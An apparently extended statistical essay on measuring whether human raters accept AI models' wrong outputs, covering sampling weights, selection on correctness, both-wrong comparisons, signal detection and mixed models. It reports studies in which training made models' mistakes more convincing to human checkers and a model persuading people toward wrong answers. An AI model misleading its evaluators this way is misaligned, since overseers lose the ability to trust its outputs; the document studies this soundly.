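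This uncertainty was unnecessary, because a program can check correctness on both datasets without a rater. Wen and colleagues must have scored both models on more than the 250 questions, or they could not have sorted questions into strata before sampling. Scoring every available question would remove sampling error from both the change in correctness on the dataset and the shares used for the weights. They would then need the sample only for what people had to judge.

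None of this affects the increases in false positive rates, which were measured only on both-wrong questions. If Wen and colleagues chose those questions at random from all the both-wrong questions, the rates can be calculated without weights.

### What balancing does to the headline figures

The raters in the earlier example accept 80% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones. When half the outputs are right, these raters make the correct decision in 75% of cases, and 73% of the outputs they accept are right. When 95% of outputs are right, the figures rise to 79.5% and 98%.

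The balance can even reverse a comparison. The table adds two less careful kinds of rater.

| Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Accuracy when 50% are right | Accuracy when 95% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 75% | 79.5% |
| 90% | 60% | 65% | 87.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 95% |

The raters who accept everything do worst in the balanced sample but best in the realistic one, although they never catch a mistake. The same reversal can happen between two models. If the first row describes how people judge model A's outputs and the second row how they judge model B's, A's outputs will appear easier to judge in a balanced study, and B's will appear easier in a study with the natural mix. Both results would be correct for their own mix of outputs, so an accuracy figure is of little use unless the study also reports the mix or the two acceptance rates behind the figure.

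Medical statisticians treat this as a well-known mistake. *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* advises against using a sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people to directly calculate the chance that a person with a positive test is ill. It recommends taking the test's sensitivity and specificity from the balanced sample and combining them with the true frequency of the disease.

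In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) examined whether an automatic judge classifies models' failures on mathematics problems as people do. Native speakers of eleven languages reviewed 179 solutions, which Beesetty had largely selected to balance the judge's own verdicts. As a result, the reviewers judged 142 of the 179 solutions (79%) wrong, while the automatic judge had marked 67% of the full set of 2,316 as wrong. Two languages supplied 61 of the 179 because Beesetty had all their solutions reviewed. Beesetty warns that rates from the sample "should not be read as corpus rates".

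Weights could correct much of this imbalance, because a program drew the sample by fixed rules. They could not correct all of it, because Beesetty left out very long solutions in the other nine languages, which removed more of the most verbose model's work than of any other model's.

In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the researchers checked an automatic judge against experts on 15 outputs from each of nine models, spread evenly over the judge's possible scores. This spread tests the judge on borderline cases as well as common ones, so the researchers describe the results as the judge's reliability on that sample, not as its average agreement with experts across the benchmark.

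### Late, missing and extreme weights

Wen and colleagues mention in a footnote that they had first focused on a different set of questions and "later reweighted them". Calculating weights late is not a fault in itself, because the chances of selection determine the correct weights. The risk is that researchers who have seen the results can still choose which pool the sample represents, how finely to divide it, and whether to merge small strata. Each choice can change the headline figure. Writing down the strata and their shares before collecting judgments removes most of that freedom.

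Using early judgments to decide where to collect later ones can bias weighted estimates. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues used a small first round of human labels to decide how many more to collect from each stratum, then pooled both rounds. This improved the estimates for most of the 19 question-answering systems they studied. But the pooled estimates could be biased because the first labels had influenced their own weights, and the nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

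Researchers may also weight an estimate but forget to do the same for its significance test. Wen and colleagues weighted their published error rates but don't say whether they weighted each rater's rates for the paired t-tests. If they didn't, the p-values refer to the sample's mix of questions: 40% both-right, 40% both-wrong and 20% differing.

Weighting can reverse the direction of a result. Suppose raters' errors rise by 20 points on both-wrong questions after training, fall by 5 points on both-right questions and stay the same on the rest. The unweighted error rate rises by 6 points. If 70% of all questions are both-right and 10% both-wrong, the weighted rate falls by 1.5 points. An unweighted test could give a small p-value for an increase when the true overall change was a decrease. I know of no evidence that this happened here, but only weighted tests, or results for each stratum,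 could rule it out.

Very large weights make an estimate imprecise even when they are correct. *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) describes this as a well-known weakness of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, the standard method of dividing each result by its chance of selection. If two strata each make up half the pool, and researchers take 245 questions from one and five from the other, the 250 questions have a Kish effective sample size of about 20. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the five questions, so more judgments in the stratum with 245 would barely reduce it.

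In a real case, Liu and colleagues used an automatic judge's confidence to decide where human labels were most needed. For one system, the judge rated the answers in the top-scoring stratum as almost certain to be supported by the evidence they cited, so the procedure cut that stratum from 25 human labels to five. People found support for only 77% of those answers. Compared with proportional sampling, the procedure raised the mean squared error by 71.7% for this system but lowered it by 49.5% for another. Making the judge's probabilities less extreme reduced the error in 20 of 27 tests, and making them more extreme increased it in 26.

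Researchers can cap the largest weights, but the estimate is then biased towards the strata they over-sampled. It is better to sample enough questions from every large stratum at the start. Liu and colleagues recommend proportional sampling within strata as the starting point, which seems sensible for any study whose main result is an overall rate.

### When the question is about errors alone

Researchers who want to know only how often people accept wrong outputs need a large set of wrong outputs. If a model is right 95% of the time, they would have to pay for judgments on 2,000 randomly chosen outputs to get about 100 on wrong ones. Picking 100 wrong outputs directly gives the same information about them for a twentieth of the cost. If researchers choose at random among the wrong outputs, they don't need to correct the false positive rate for how common mistakes are. They still need some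 right outputs for comparison and to discourage raters from rejecting everything.

If balancing a sample changes how raters make decisions, weights cannot undo that change. Reweighting assumes that raters would make the same decisions if mistakes were rare, and research on visual search suggests that they might not. People who expect a target to be rare become less willing to report one. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

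If raters behave the same way with language models, a balanced study will underestimate how many mistakes people miss in ordinary use. However, the direction of the effect may depend on feedback. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people classified items one at a time. When people learned after each answer whether they had been right, they became more reluctant to report the rare category. Without that feedback, they began to apply the category more broadly. Raters who did the same with model outputs would catch more mistakes but also reject more correct outputs. Searching an image is a different task from checking an argument or a program, so these results justify testing for the effect in human studies of AI models, but not adjusting those studies' numbers. A fairly simple test would give one group of raters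 a balanced set of outputs and another group a set with few mistakes, then compare how often each group accepts the same wrong outputs.

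## Is it fair to compare models only on their wrong answers?

To find out which of two models makes mistakes that fool people more, a researcher might measure how often raters accept each model's wrong answers. This comparison is usually unfair because the models get different questions wrong.

Suppose a test has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. Raters accept 20% of wrong answers to easy questions and 60% of wrong answers to hard ones, whichever model wrote them.

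| | Wrong on easy questions | Wrong on hard questions | Wrong answers accepted | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 30 | 6 + 18 = 24 | 40% |
| Model B | 5 | 25 | 1 + 15 = 16 | 53% |

Model B appears to be 13 points more convincing, even though raters treat both models' mistakes the same way. Its rate is higher because it makes few of the easy mistakes that raters usually catch. If it made none, its rate would be 60%. More data would not remove this bias. The rates would also mislead anyone choosing between the models, because per 100 questions, raters accept 24 wrong answers from A and only 16 from B.

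### Selection on an outcome

The comparison is unfair because the models' own answers determine which questions are included. A and B get different questions wrong, so they are compared on different sets of questions. Frauen and colleagues described a similar imbalance in a system that sends harder requests to one model and so makes it look worse. In this case, both models answer all 100 questions, and the imbalance appears when the researcher discards the right answers.

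The same thing can happen in a vaccine trial. Suppose a vaccine prevents most infections in healthy people but few in frail ones. The vaccinated people who still catch the disease will be frailer, on average, than the unvaccinated people who catch it. They may be sicker too, even if the vaccine makes nobody's illness worse.

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, give an exact formula for the gap that such selection creates. Their subject is whether a model's written reasoning really leads to its answer, which researchers sometimes measure only on questions the model got right. Let C be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if not, and let A be 1 if its reasoning passes the test and 0 if not. Writing E for the average over all questions, the pass rate among correct answers is E[AC]/E[C]. Subtracting the pass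 rate over all questions gives

E[AC]/E[C] − E[A] = (E[AC] − E[A]E[C])/E[C] = Cov(A, C)/P(C=1).

The covariance, Cov(A, C), is positive if passes are more common among correct answers and negative if they are less common. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds regardless of why passing and correctness are related.

The same calculation works for wrong answers. In the example, W replaces C and is 1 if the model is wrong, and A is now the chance that raters would accept a wrong answer to the question, which averages 40% over the whole test. Model A is wrong on 60% of both easy and hard questions, so the covariance is zero and raters accept 40% of its wrong answers, the same as the average. For model B, the covariance is 0.16 − 0.40 × 0.30, or 0.04. Dividing this by its error rate of 0.30 gives 13 points, which is all of its apparent disadvantage. Because the covariance is divided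 by the error rate, the same covariance distorts the result more for a more accurate model.

Pan and Pan gave models arithmetic problems made of linked steps, changed the value of one step, and checked whether the model gave the answer that followed from the new value. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company ZhipuAI, gave that answer on 507 of 1,000 problems (50.7%). Among the 515 problems it had solved in their original version, it did so on 299 (58.1%), which is 7.4 points higher (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 10.4). Keeping only the problems it had got wrong would have given 208 of 485 (42.9%). For three other models with imperfect accuracy, the gaps between solved problems and all problems were 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, and the first two could easily be chance.

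These figures concern models' reasoning traces, and no human raters took part, so the bias in a study of whether people accept wrong outputs could be larger or smaller.

Pan and Pan's results suggest that adjusting for difficulty is a poor substitute for using the same questions. They measured difficulty by the number of editable steps. Differences in that number accounted for 42.8% of GLM-5.3's gap, but reweighting the correct answers by it removed only 23–34%. The measure was also rather crude, since the model passed the test on 92% of problems with one editable step, 38% of those with three and 55% of those with eleven. A researcher who adjusts a human study for labels such as "easy" and "hard" may have the same trouble.

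Selection can even reverse a ranking. In a simulation by Pan and Pan, one model passed on 45% of all problems and another on 70%, but among correct answers the rates were 50.4% and 30.8%. The reversal required the first model to have shortcuts to many right answers, and Pan and Pan did not detect such shortcuts in their main tests.

### Questions that both models get wrong

Wen and colleagues avoided this comparison by calculating false positive rates only on questions that both models got wrong. In the example, suppose that A also fails all 30 questions that B fails. Raters then accept 16 of the 30 wrong answers from each model, a rate of 53%. A's other 30 wrong answers are to 25 easy questions and five hard ones. Raters accept only eight of them, which lowers A's overall rate to 40%.

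Medical statisticians call this kind of set a principal stratum. In 2002 Frangakis and Rubin introduced principal stratification, which groups patients by what would happen to them under each of two treatments. For trials where some patients die, for instance, *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* distinguishes patients who would survive under either treatment, only under the new one, only under the old one, or under neither. The effect of treatment on later health has a clear meaning only for the first group, because patients in the other groups would die under at least one of the treatments and have no later health to measure.

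With two models, A and B, each question falls into one of four groups: both right, only A right, only B right, or both wrong. Raters can wrongly accept an output only if it is wrong, so both models have a false positive rate only in the both-wrong group. *Estimating the Complier Average Causal Effect in Randomised Controlled Trials with Non-Compliance* (2025) reports that Frangakis and Rubin proved that a comparison within such a group is a well-defined causal effect, because it compares two treatments on the same units. In a clinical trial, the treatment a patient actually receives cannot change the patient's group, so the groups serve the same purpose as a fact recorded before the trial, as *Hard, harder, hardest* explains.

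The method is difficult to apply in medicine because a patient usually receives only one of the treatments. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* notes that researchers need untestable assumptions to decide who belongs to the group of interest. Statisticians disagree about whether the method is worth using given these assumptions. At a panel recorded in *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen objected to it, saying of the people who would catch HIV with or without a vaccine, "You have no idea who those individuals are." Devan Mehrotra defended the method, which his team had used for the main analysis of a large trial.

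This objection is much weaker for language models. Both models can answer every question, so an answer key shows directly which questions both got wrong. But another criticism still applies, because *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* warns that an effect within a small or non-existent group may be of unclear use for decisions. In the example, the both-wrong comparison correctly shows that the two models' mistakes are equally convincing, but a buyer also needs to know that B makes half as many.

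### What the both-wrong set leaves out

The questions that both models get wrong are usually hard, and there are fewer of them as models improve. If two models are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 25 questions in 10,000. If their errors coincide completely, both will be wrong on 500. Real models will probably fall somewhere between, but a comparison on these questions still describes an unusual part of what users ask.

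The set also excludes new mistakes. If a model answered a question correctly before training and gets it wrong afterwards, that failure doesn't count towards the false positive rate, however convincing it is. Wen and colleagues had raters judge 50 questions that only one model got right, so they had some evidence about new mistakes, but probably from no more than a few dozen questions.

Wen and colleagues' reading questions may be an exception to the rule about difficulty. Each question has two options, so when both models are wrong they have chosen the same one, which makes the comparison unusually clean. However, Chandna and colleagues found that the released starting model almost always answered B, so most of its mistakes were on questions where the right answer was A. If the trained model did the same, the questions both models got wrong would be roughly those where the right answer was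 A, whether easy or hard. The results would then cover a broader range of questions than the method normally provides, but only because the models' answers hardly depended on the questions.

Chance also affects which questions enter the set, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If the two models fail independently, a question's chance of entering is the product of their chances of failing it, so a question that each fails 90% of the time has an 81% chance of entering, while one that each fails 30% of the time has a 9% chance. The comparison remains fair because both models are compared on the same questions. But it gives most weight to questions that both usually fail, and a second set of outputs would produce a somewhat different set of questions. Researchers can set a model to always choose its most likely next word, which reduces this variation but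 doesn't always remove it. Pan and Pan used that setting and still sometimes received different responses to the same request.

Finally, two wrong outputs may not be equally wrong. A program that failed a single test counted as wrong in Wen and colleagues' study, and so did one that failed them all. They show four pairs of wrong programs with the share of tests each passed:

| Starting model's program | Trained model's program |
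|---|---|
| 58.3% | 26.8% |
| 0% | 26.8% |
| 34.2% | 44.7% |
| 58.1% | 32.6% |

The trained model's program was closer to correct in two of the four pairs and further from correct in the other two. Wen and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate how raters were misled, so the examples don't show which was more common. If the trained model's wrong programs generally passed more tests, part of the rise in false positives would reflect better programs. A simple check would be to report the average share of tests passed by each model's wrong programs. Comparing only wrong programs that pass similar shares would answer the narrower question of which model is more convincing when its programs are equally wrong, but it would again select on something that training can change.

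### One starting model, two false positive rates

Wen and colleagues used the same starting model in both of their reading comparisons, but its false positive rate was 41.0% in one and 46.7% in the other. One likely reason is that the two trained models made different mistakes, so the both-wrong set differed between comparisons. Chance alone could also explain the 5.7-point difference, which has a standard error of about 7 points if the two sets, of about 100 questions each, are treated as independent.

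The raters may also have behaved differently in the two comparisons. The starting model's overall error rate covers every kind of question, so it should be the same in both apart from chance. It was 42.9% in the comparison with the lower false positive rate and 40.8% in the other. So raters in the second comparison accepted more of the wrong outputs in the both-wrong set but made slightly fewer errors overall. We would expect this if they were more willing to accept outputs of every kind, because they would also reject fewer right ones. The published rates are compatible with all three explanations.

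The trained models' rates of 65.1% and 70.2% do not show that the general reward produced a more convincing model than the task-specific one. The rates were higher than the starting model's on the same questions by nearly equal amounts, 24.1 and 23.5 points. These two increases also come from different sets of questions. Comparing the trained models directly would require questions that both got wrong, and comparing all three versions would require questions that all three got wrong.

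### Dropping problems that a model always solves

Kirchner and colleagues instead dropped problems for which a version's 128 solutions were all correct or all incorrect. For each remaining problem, they selected up to one correct and one incorrect solution from each version for raters to judge.

Using one wrong solution from each remaining problem, however rarely the model fails it, removes much of the bias in the naive comparison. The naive comparison collects a model's mistakes as they occur, so a problem that the model fails half the time contributes 50 times as many mistakes as one that it fails once in 100 attempts.

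But which problems remain still depends on the model. If a model solves a problem 99% of the time, there is a 72% chance that at least one of its 128 solutions is wrong. If it solves the problem 99.9% of the time, the chance is 12%. So as a model improves, its easiest problems drop out, and problems it never used to solve come in. When one version's solutions to a problem were all right or all wrong, it isn't clear whether Kirchner and colleagues dropped the problem for every version or only for that one. All versions would have the same problems only if they dropped it for every version.

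If they dropped problems separately for each version, the bias would probably work against their main finding. The helpful prover solved more problems in later rounds, so its remaining problems would have been harder, yet raters checked its solutions more accurately. For the model trained only to be correct, the same bias would exaggerate the decline in raters' accuracy, because that model also became much better at solving problems.

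A similar issue affects their finding that this decline was steepest on problems the model could not solve reliably. They appear to have divided each version's problems into four groups by that version's own accuracy. A strong version's lowest group would then contain harder problems than a weak version's lowest group. Grouping problems by the starting model's accuracy would avoid this, because later training cannot change that accuracy.

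### Being fooled and being lenient

Even on a fair set of questions, a false positive rate can rise just because raters accept more outputs of every kind, right or wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates this leniency from a weaker ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

The theory assumes that each output gives the rater an impression of how correct it is. Impressions of right outputs form one bell curve and impressions of wrong outputs form another, lower on the same scale. The rater accepts any output whose impression exceeds a threshold. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is d-prime (d′). If raters accept a share H of right outputs and a share F of wrong ones, then

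d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. The threshold is c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2. It is zero when raters make the two kinds of error equally often and negative when they lean towards accepting.

| | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| After training, raters more lenient | 85% | 50% | 1.04 | −0.52 |
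| After training, raters more easily fooled | 70% | 50% | 0.52 | −0.26 |

The false positive rate rises by 20 points in both lower rows. In the middle row, d′ hardly changes, so raters can tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. In the bottom row, d′ falls by half.

Raters who cannot tell which model wrote an output cannot be more lenient toward one model than the other. A lower c for one model then means that its outputs look more convincing, whether they are right or wrong. This can still do harm, because people accept more of the model's mistakes, but it does not mean that those mistakes are harder to distinguish from right answers.

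*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) provides real figures for this calculation. In the experiment, people took a quiz while a partner in a chat window argued for one of two answers. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who was paid for persuading them. For each question, the researchers chose at random whether the partner should argue for the right answer or the wrong one. This prevented selection on correctness, because the partner's ability could not affect which questions had an argument for the wrong answer.

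When the partner argued for the right answer, people chose it 88.6% of the time with Claude and 85.1% with a human. When the partner argued for the wrong answer, people chose that answer 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human. Claude's advantage looks three times as large when arguing for the wrong answer (10.3 points) as when arguing for the right one (3.5 points). But d′ differs fairly little, at about 1.32 for Claude and 1.42 for human partners, while c is −0.55 for Claude and −0.33 for humans. So most of Claude's advantage came from people following it more often whichever answer it argued for. The calculation is rough because it uses averages over many people with different thresholds, and because quiz takers could also rely on what they already knew.

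Random assignment also has a drawback, because it measures how well a model argues for a wrong answer when told to. Wen and colleagues wanted to study mistakes that a model makes without being told to deceive, and a model might be more convincing in one case than in the other.

Their published figures allow a partial check for leniency. With the general reading reward, wrong acceptances rose by about nine per 100 outputs and wrong rejections fell by about two. If correctness did not change in the other two comparisons, wrong acceptances rose by about 11 per 100 and wrong rejections by about five with the task-specific reading reward. With programs, under the same assumption, wrong acceptances rose by about 14 per 100 and wrong rejections stayed the same.

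If raters only became more lenient, wrong rejections would fall. In the middle row of the table above, which assumes equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, wrong acceptances rise by ten per 100, but wrong rejections fall by only 7.5. The raters in Wen and colleagues' study therefore seem to have become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, most clearly in the task-specific comparison. This supports the paper's conclusion better than the false positive rates alone, although it depends on the same uncertain weights and correctness estimates as before.

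The confidence ratings could provide a much better test. Raters used five levels, so researchers can set the cutoff between rejection and acceptance in four places and calculate H and F for each. The four pairs of rates would move along the same curve if training only made raters more lenient, but the curve would shift if training made them easier to fool. The payment scheme distorted the ratings, but this test uses only their order. It also requires ratings of right outputs, and the paper shows the distribution only for wrong ones. Among those, training led raters to accept more reading answers with 100% confidence, and more programs mainly with 75% confidence.

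### What to report instead

A both-wrong false positive rate is worth reporting alongside the acceptance rate for right outputs, which can be measured on the both-right questions. Those questions are probably easier than the both-wrong ones, so a d′ calculated from the two sets partly reflects the difference in difficulty. It can still be used to compare the models, since both face the same questions. Where the model produces both a right and a wrong solution to the same problem, it is better to use that pair, as Kirchner and colleagues did.

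Readers also need the number of questions in each of the four groups, counted over the whole pool, not just the sample that raters judged. These counts show how small a part of the test the both-wrong set is, and how many mistakes training removed or added. For people who will use the models, the most relevant figure may be the number of wrong outputs that raters accept per 100 questions, which was 24 for A and 16 for B in the opening example. This figure involves no selection on correctness because every question stays in the denominator. But it depends on both how often a model is wrong and how convincing its mistakes are, so it can't replace the other rates.

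When a study compares many models, there may be too few questions that all of them get wrong. Researchers can instead generate several outputs from each model for every question on a fixed list, then compare the wrong outputs on the questions that every model fails at least once. If a program can check correctness, this takes only computing time until the raters begin.

A claim about a selected set should name that set. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), a study of models that give in to pressure and repeat a false answer, does this well. It includes only questions that a model first answered correctly and later got wrong under pressure, so each model has its own set. The paper states that its measure "does not equal a population-wide change in collapse probability". A similar statement of Wen and colleagues' result on programs would be that, among problems where both models' programs failed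 at least one test, raters accepted 29.6% of the starting model's programs and 47.9% of the trained model's.

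## What does a paired test on each rater's scores show, and how many raters are enough?

Even on a fair set of questions, two models' error rates will differ somewhat by chance. Formulas that treat every judgment as independent can understate this variation, because a few people make all the judgments. Wen and colleagues therefore treated each rater, rather than each judgment, as one data point in their paired t-tests.

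### How the test works

For each rater, the researcher subtracts the error rate on the starting model's outputs from the error rate on the trained model's. Each rater then supplies a single number, d. If R raters have differences with an average of d̄ and a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the average is s/√R, and the test statistic is

t = d̄ / (s/√R).

The p-value comes from a t-distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom, which allows for the uncertainty in estimating s from a few people. For p to fall below 0.05, t must exceed 2.03 with 35 raters, 2.26 with ten and 4.30 with three.

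Subtracting one of a rater's scores from the other cancels anything that affects both equally. For example, if carelessness raises a rater's error rate by 10 percentage points on both models, d stays the same.

The test also prevents a few gullible raters from producing a significant result on their own. Suppose ten raters each judge 50 outputs from each model. Nine of them misjudge 20% of both models' outputs, while the tenth misjudges 20% of the starting model's and 90% of the trained model's. The overall error rate rises from 20% to 27%. If the researcher treats the 1,000 judgments as independent, p is about 0.009. In the paired test, the ten raters' differences average 7 percentage points with a standard error of 7, so t is 1 and p is 0.34. The larger p-value is sensible because nine of the ten raters showed no effect.

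The test assumes that the raters work independently, that they resemble the people the claim is about, and that each receives a fair sample of both models' outputs. The differences between each rater's average scores for the two models should also roughly follow a bell curve, which matters more with ten raters than with 35. The test weights every rater equally, so someone who judged five outputs has as much influence as someone who judged 50.

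### When each rater sees a question once

A typical paired test in medicine compares measurements of the same patient before and after treatment. Wen and colleagues' pairs are less closely matched. Each pair consists of one rater's error rates on the starting model and the trained model, and because no rater saw a question twice, the two rates come from different questions. The pairing controls for the rater's habits but not for differences in difficulty between the two sets of questions.

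This does no harm if the researchers assign outputs at random and each output gets one judgment. A rater may get harder questions for one model, but this luck varies from rater to rater, so it adds to the spread of the differences and therefore to s. The test then allows for variation between questions as well as between raters. When both models answer the same questions, the test slightly overstates the uncertainty, because difficulty cancels in the overall comparison but still adds to the spread between individual raters.

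Wen and colleagues assigned questions at random. They don't say how many judgments they collected for each output, but the total time they report, 150 hours, suggests that most outputs got only one. With one judgment per output, each reading comparison would take up to 25 hours, at three minutes per judgment, and the programs would take about 76 hours, at their average of roughly nine minutes. The extra study of models trained with a perfect reward would add about 32 hours if raters judged only the new models' outputs. The total is close to 150 hours, and two judgments per output would take about twice as long. Some programs must have had two judgments, because Wen and colleagues report a correlation between raters' verdicts.

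One published result fits this estimate badly. With the general reading reward, the error rate rose by 7.4 points with a p-value of 0.003, which implies a standard error of about 2.3 points. But 250 judgments per model would give a standard error of about 4.4 points even if the raters were interchangeable. Either the outputs had several judgments each, or the average of the raters' own differences was well above 7.4 points, perhaps because the test used unweighted rates. The number of raters is also unclear. Wen and colleagues report that 76% of raters did worse on this trained model, which is impossible with 35 people, since 26 would be 74% and 27 would be 77%. A list of each rater's two error rates and number of judgments would resolve both questions.

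### The programming result

The error rate rose by 14.4 points in the programming comparison, more than in the general reading one, but the evidence for the rise is much weaker. If the ten raters' differences also averaged about 14.4 points, the published p-value of 0.049 is enough to reconstruct the rest of the test.

With nine degrees of freedom, a p-value of 0.049 corresponds to a t of 2.27. The standard error is 14.4/2.27, or 6.3 points, and the 95% confidence interval extends 2.26 standard errors to either side of the 14.4-point estimate, from about 0 to 29 points. So the data are compatible with almost no effect and with one twice as large as the estimate. Treating the 250 judgments per model as independent, instead of using the rater as the unit, would have given a p-value of about 0.001.

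The standard error also implies that the raters' differences had a standard deviation of 20 points. If each rater judged 25 programs from each model, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 14 points. The extra spread suggests that the trained model misled some raters considerably more than others, though ten raters are too few to measure this variation well.

A sign test is a useful check because it counts only the direction of each rater's difference, not its size. Nine of the ten raters did worse on the trained model's programs. If each rater were equally likely to do better or worse, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would happen about 2% of the time (p = 0.02). This makes it less likely that one or two extreme raters account for the result. But if one more rater had done better, the split would have been eight to two and p would have been 0.11.

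The evidence that programming errors rose is therefore reasonable but not strong. If the true rise were 14.4 points, a repeat of the study with ten new raters would have about an even chance of reaching significance. The t-test did not cover the headline rise of 18.3 points in the false positive rate. With about 100 questions, the standard error of that rise would be 6.8 points, before allowing for any differences between raters.

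The reading results are more certain. For the task-specific reward, the same reconstruction gives an interval from about 6 to 26 points, and the interval is nearly the same whether 17 or 35 raters took part.

### When many raters share the same outputs

The paired test on raters can badly mislead when everyone judges the same outputs. If the trained model happens to be unusually persuasive on those questions, every rater's difference rises. The spread between raters stays the same, so the standard error doesn't reflect how much the result might change with another set of questions.

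In an extreme example, *Harnessing LLMs for Reliable Academic Supervision* (Raj, 2026) compared two systems for matching students with supervisors and tracking their progress. Ten raters watched a live demonstration in which both systems handled the same five scenarios. The average scores were 4.08 and 1.23 out of 5, and a paired test on each rater's scores found a significant difference for eight of the ten. A gap that large is unlikely to be an accident of how people score. But all ten raters saw the same five scenarios, which Raj had written, so their agreement can't show how the systems would compare on other scenarios, and adding more raters to the same demonstration wouldn't change that.

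Psychologists have known about this problem since at least 1973, when Herbert Clark called it the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Researchers would test people on a short list of words, generalise to the whole language, and use a test that allowed only for variation between people. In 2012 Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny showed that social psychologists were making the same mistake with faces, stories and other materials. They recommended statistical models that treat both participants and materials as samples.

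Human studies of AI models can make this mistake by ignoring variation between either questions or raters. A test on raters that ignores variation between questions supports a claim about people in general, but only for the questions in the study. If the test is on questions and ignores variation between raters, the claim extends to questions in general but only for the raters who took part.

### Raters and questions in one model

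The remedy is a crossed mixed model, so called because raters and questions can appear in any combination. It splits each judgment into parts:

result = model's average + rater + question + rater-by-model + question-by-model + residual.

The rater term is how often a person makes mistakes in general, and the question term is how hard a question is to judge. Rater-by-model variation occurs when a model sways some raters more than others, and question-by-model variation occurs when a model is unusually misleading on some questions. The residual is all the remaining variation. Researchers usually fit a logistic version for yes-or-no judgments, but percentages are easier to follow.

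If both models answer the same questions and each rater judges equal numbers of outputs from both, the general rater and question terms cancel in the comparison. The variance of the difference between the models is then

2(rater-by-model variance/R + question-by-model variance/Q + residual variance/N),

for R raters, Q questions and N judgments per model. The factor of 2 is there because each model's average has its own error and the two variances add.

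Suppose each judgment scores 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and the three variances are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.20. With ten raters, 100 questions and 500 judgments per model, the variance is 2(0.001 + 0.0004 + 0.0004), or 0.0036, so the standard error is 6.0 points. Treating the judgments as independent would divide all three variances by 500 and give a standard error of 3.2 points. A rater-by-model variance of 0.01 is realistic, since it is about what the spread between raters in the programming comparison implies.

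| Raters | Questions | Judgments per model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 500 | 6.0 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 5.7 points |
| 10 | 500 | 500 | 5.4 points |
| 40 | 100 | 500 | 4.6 points |
| 40 | 500 | 500 | 3.8 points |

Doubling the number of judgments that each of the ten raters makes barely reduces the standard error, because the largest term in its formula depends only on the number of raters. Dividing the original 500 judgments among 40 people reduces it far more, although the researchers have to recruit and train more people.

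The formula also shows that a paired test on raters can greatly understate the standard error when they share outputs. Suppose 100 people judge the same 20 outputs from each model, with the same three variances. The paired test misses the question-by-model term, so it gives a standard error of 2.0 points when the true value is 6.6. If the two models were equally misleading on questions in general, about 55% of such studies would find a significant difference, instead of the intended 5%.

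### The right terms

A mixed model corrects the standard error only if it includes terms for the variation that affects the comparison. *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025) had three raters score each model's code and fitted a mixed model with a random term for the rater. The variance of that term was only 0.0014, and the paper concluded that the raters were highly consistent. But the term measures whether some raters give higher scores overall, a difference that cancels when the same raters score every model. The analysis had no rater-by-model term, which would have measured whether the raters favoured different models.

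*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of earlier studies of automatic short-answer marking, found that this kind of omission changes conclusions. Simpler models, which let only the overall level vary, treated systematic differences as random noise, so their results could be over-optimistic or unstable. In the fuller model, a system could be reliable on some questions and unreliable on others, and the pattern varied between studies.

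Leaving a term out of a mixed model can also make a test too cautious. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compared several language models on the same questions, which were grouped into categories. A random term for category did little to reduce the standard error of the comparison because it didn't pair the models' answers to the same question, as a term for each question did. The paper suggests comparing the mixed model's standard error with the unpaired one. If they are close, the mixed model probably lacks the term that pairs the answers.

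### How far apart raters can be

In Sadab and Sakhawat's study, eight models summarised the emotion of Bangla sentences in one to five emojis, and the same three raters scored every output for 290 sentences. With this design, analysts can separate rater-by-model variation from ordinary noise.

Sadab and Sakhawat divided the variation between the models' average scores by the residual noise, which gave a ratio of 18.6 (p < 10⁻¹⁶), and by the rater-by-model variation, which gave 0.59 (p = 0.76). The second ratio is below 1 because the raters' disagreement about the models was larger than the differences between the models' averages. All three raters favoured the same model in only five of the 28 pairs of models.

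Part of the explanation is that the raters had different tastes. One gave an extra 0.33 points for each additional emoji, another gave 0.09, and the third gave no detectable bonus. Models that produced more emojis therefore did especially well with the first rater. Rating more sentences would only have measured that rater's taste more precisely.

Sadab and Sakhawat also calculated how many raters a reliable ranking would need. They used a coefficient from 0 to 1 that estimates how much of the variation in the models' average scores reflects real differences. Their study's coefficient was 0.34. With the same 290 sentences, they would need 27 raters to reach the conventional threshold of 0.8 and 70 to reach 0.9. With three raters, no number of sentences would be enough.

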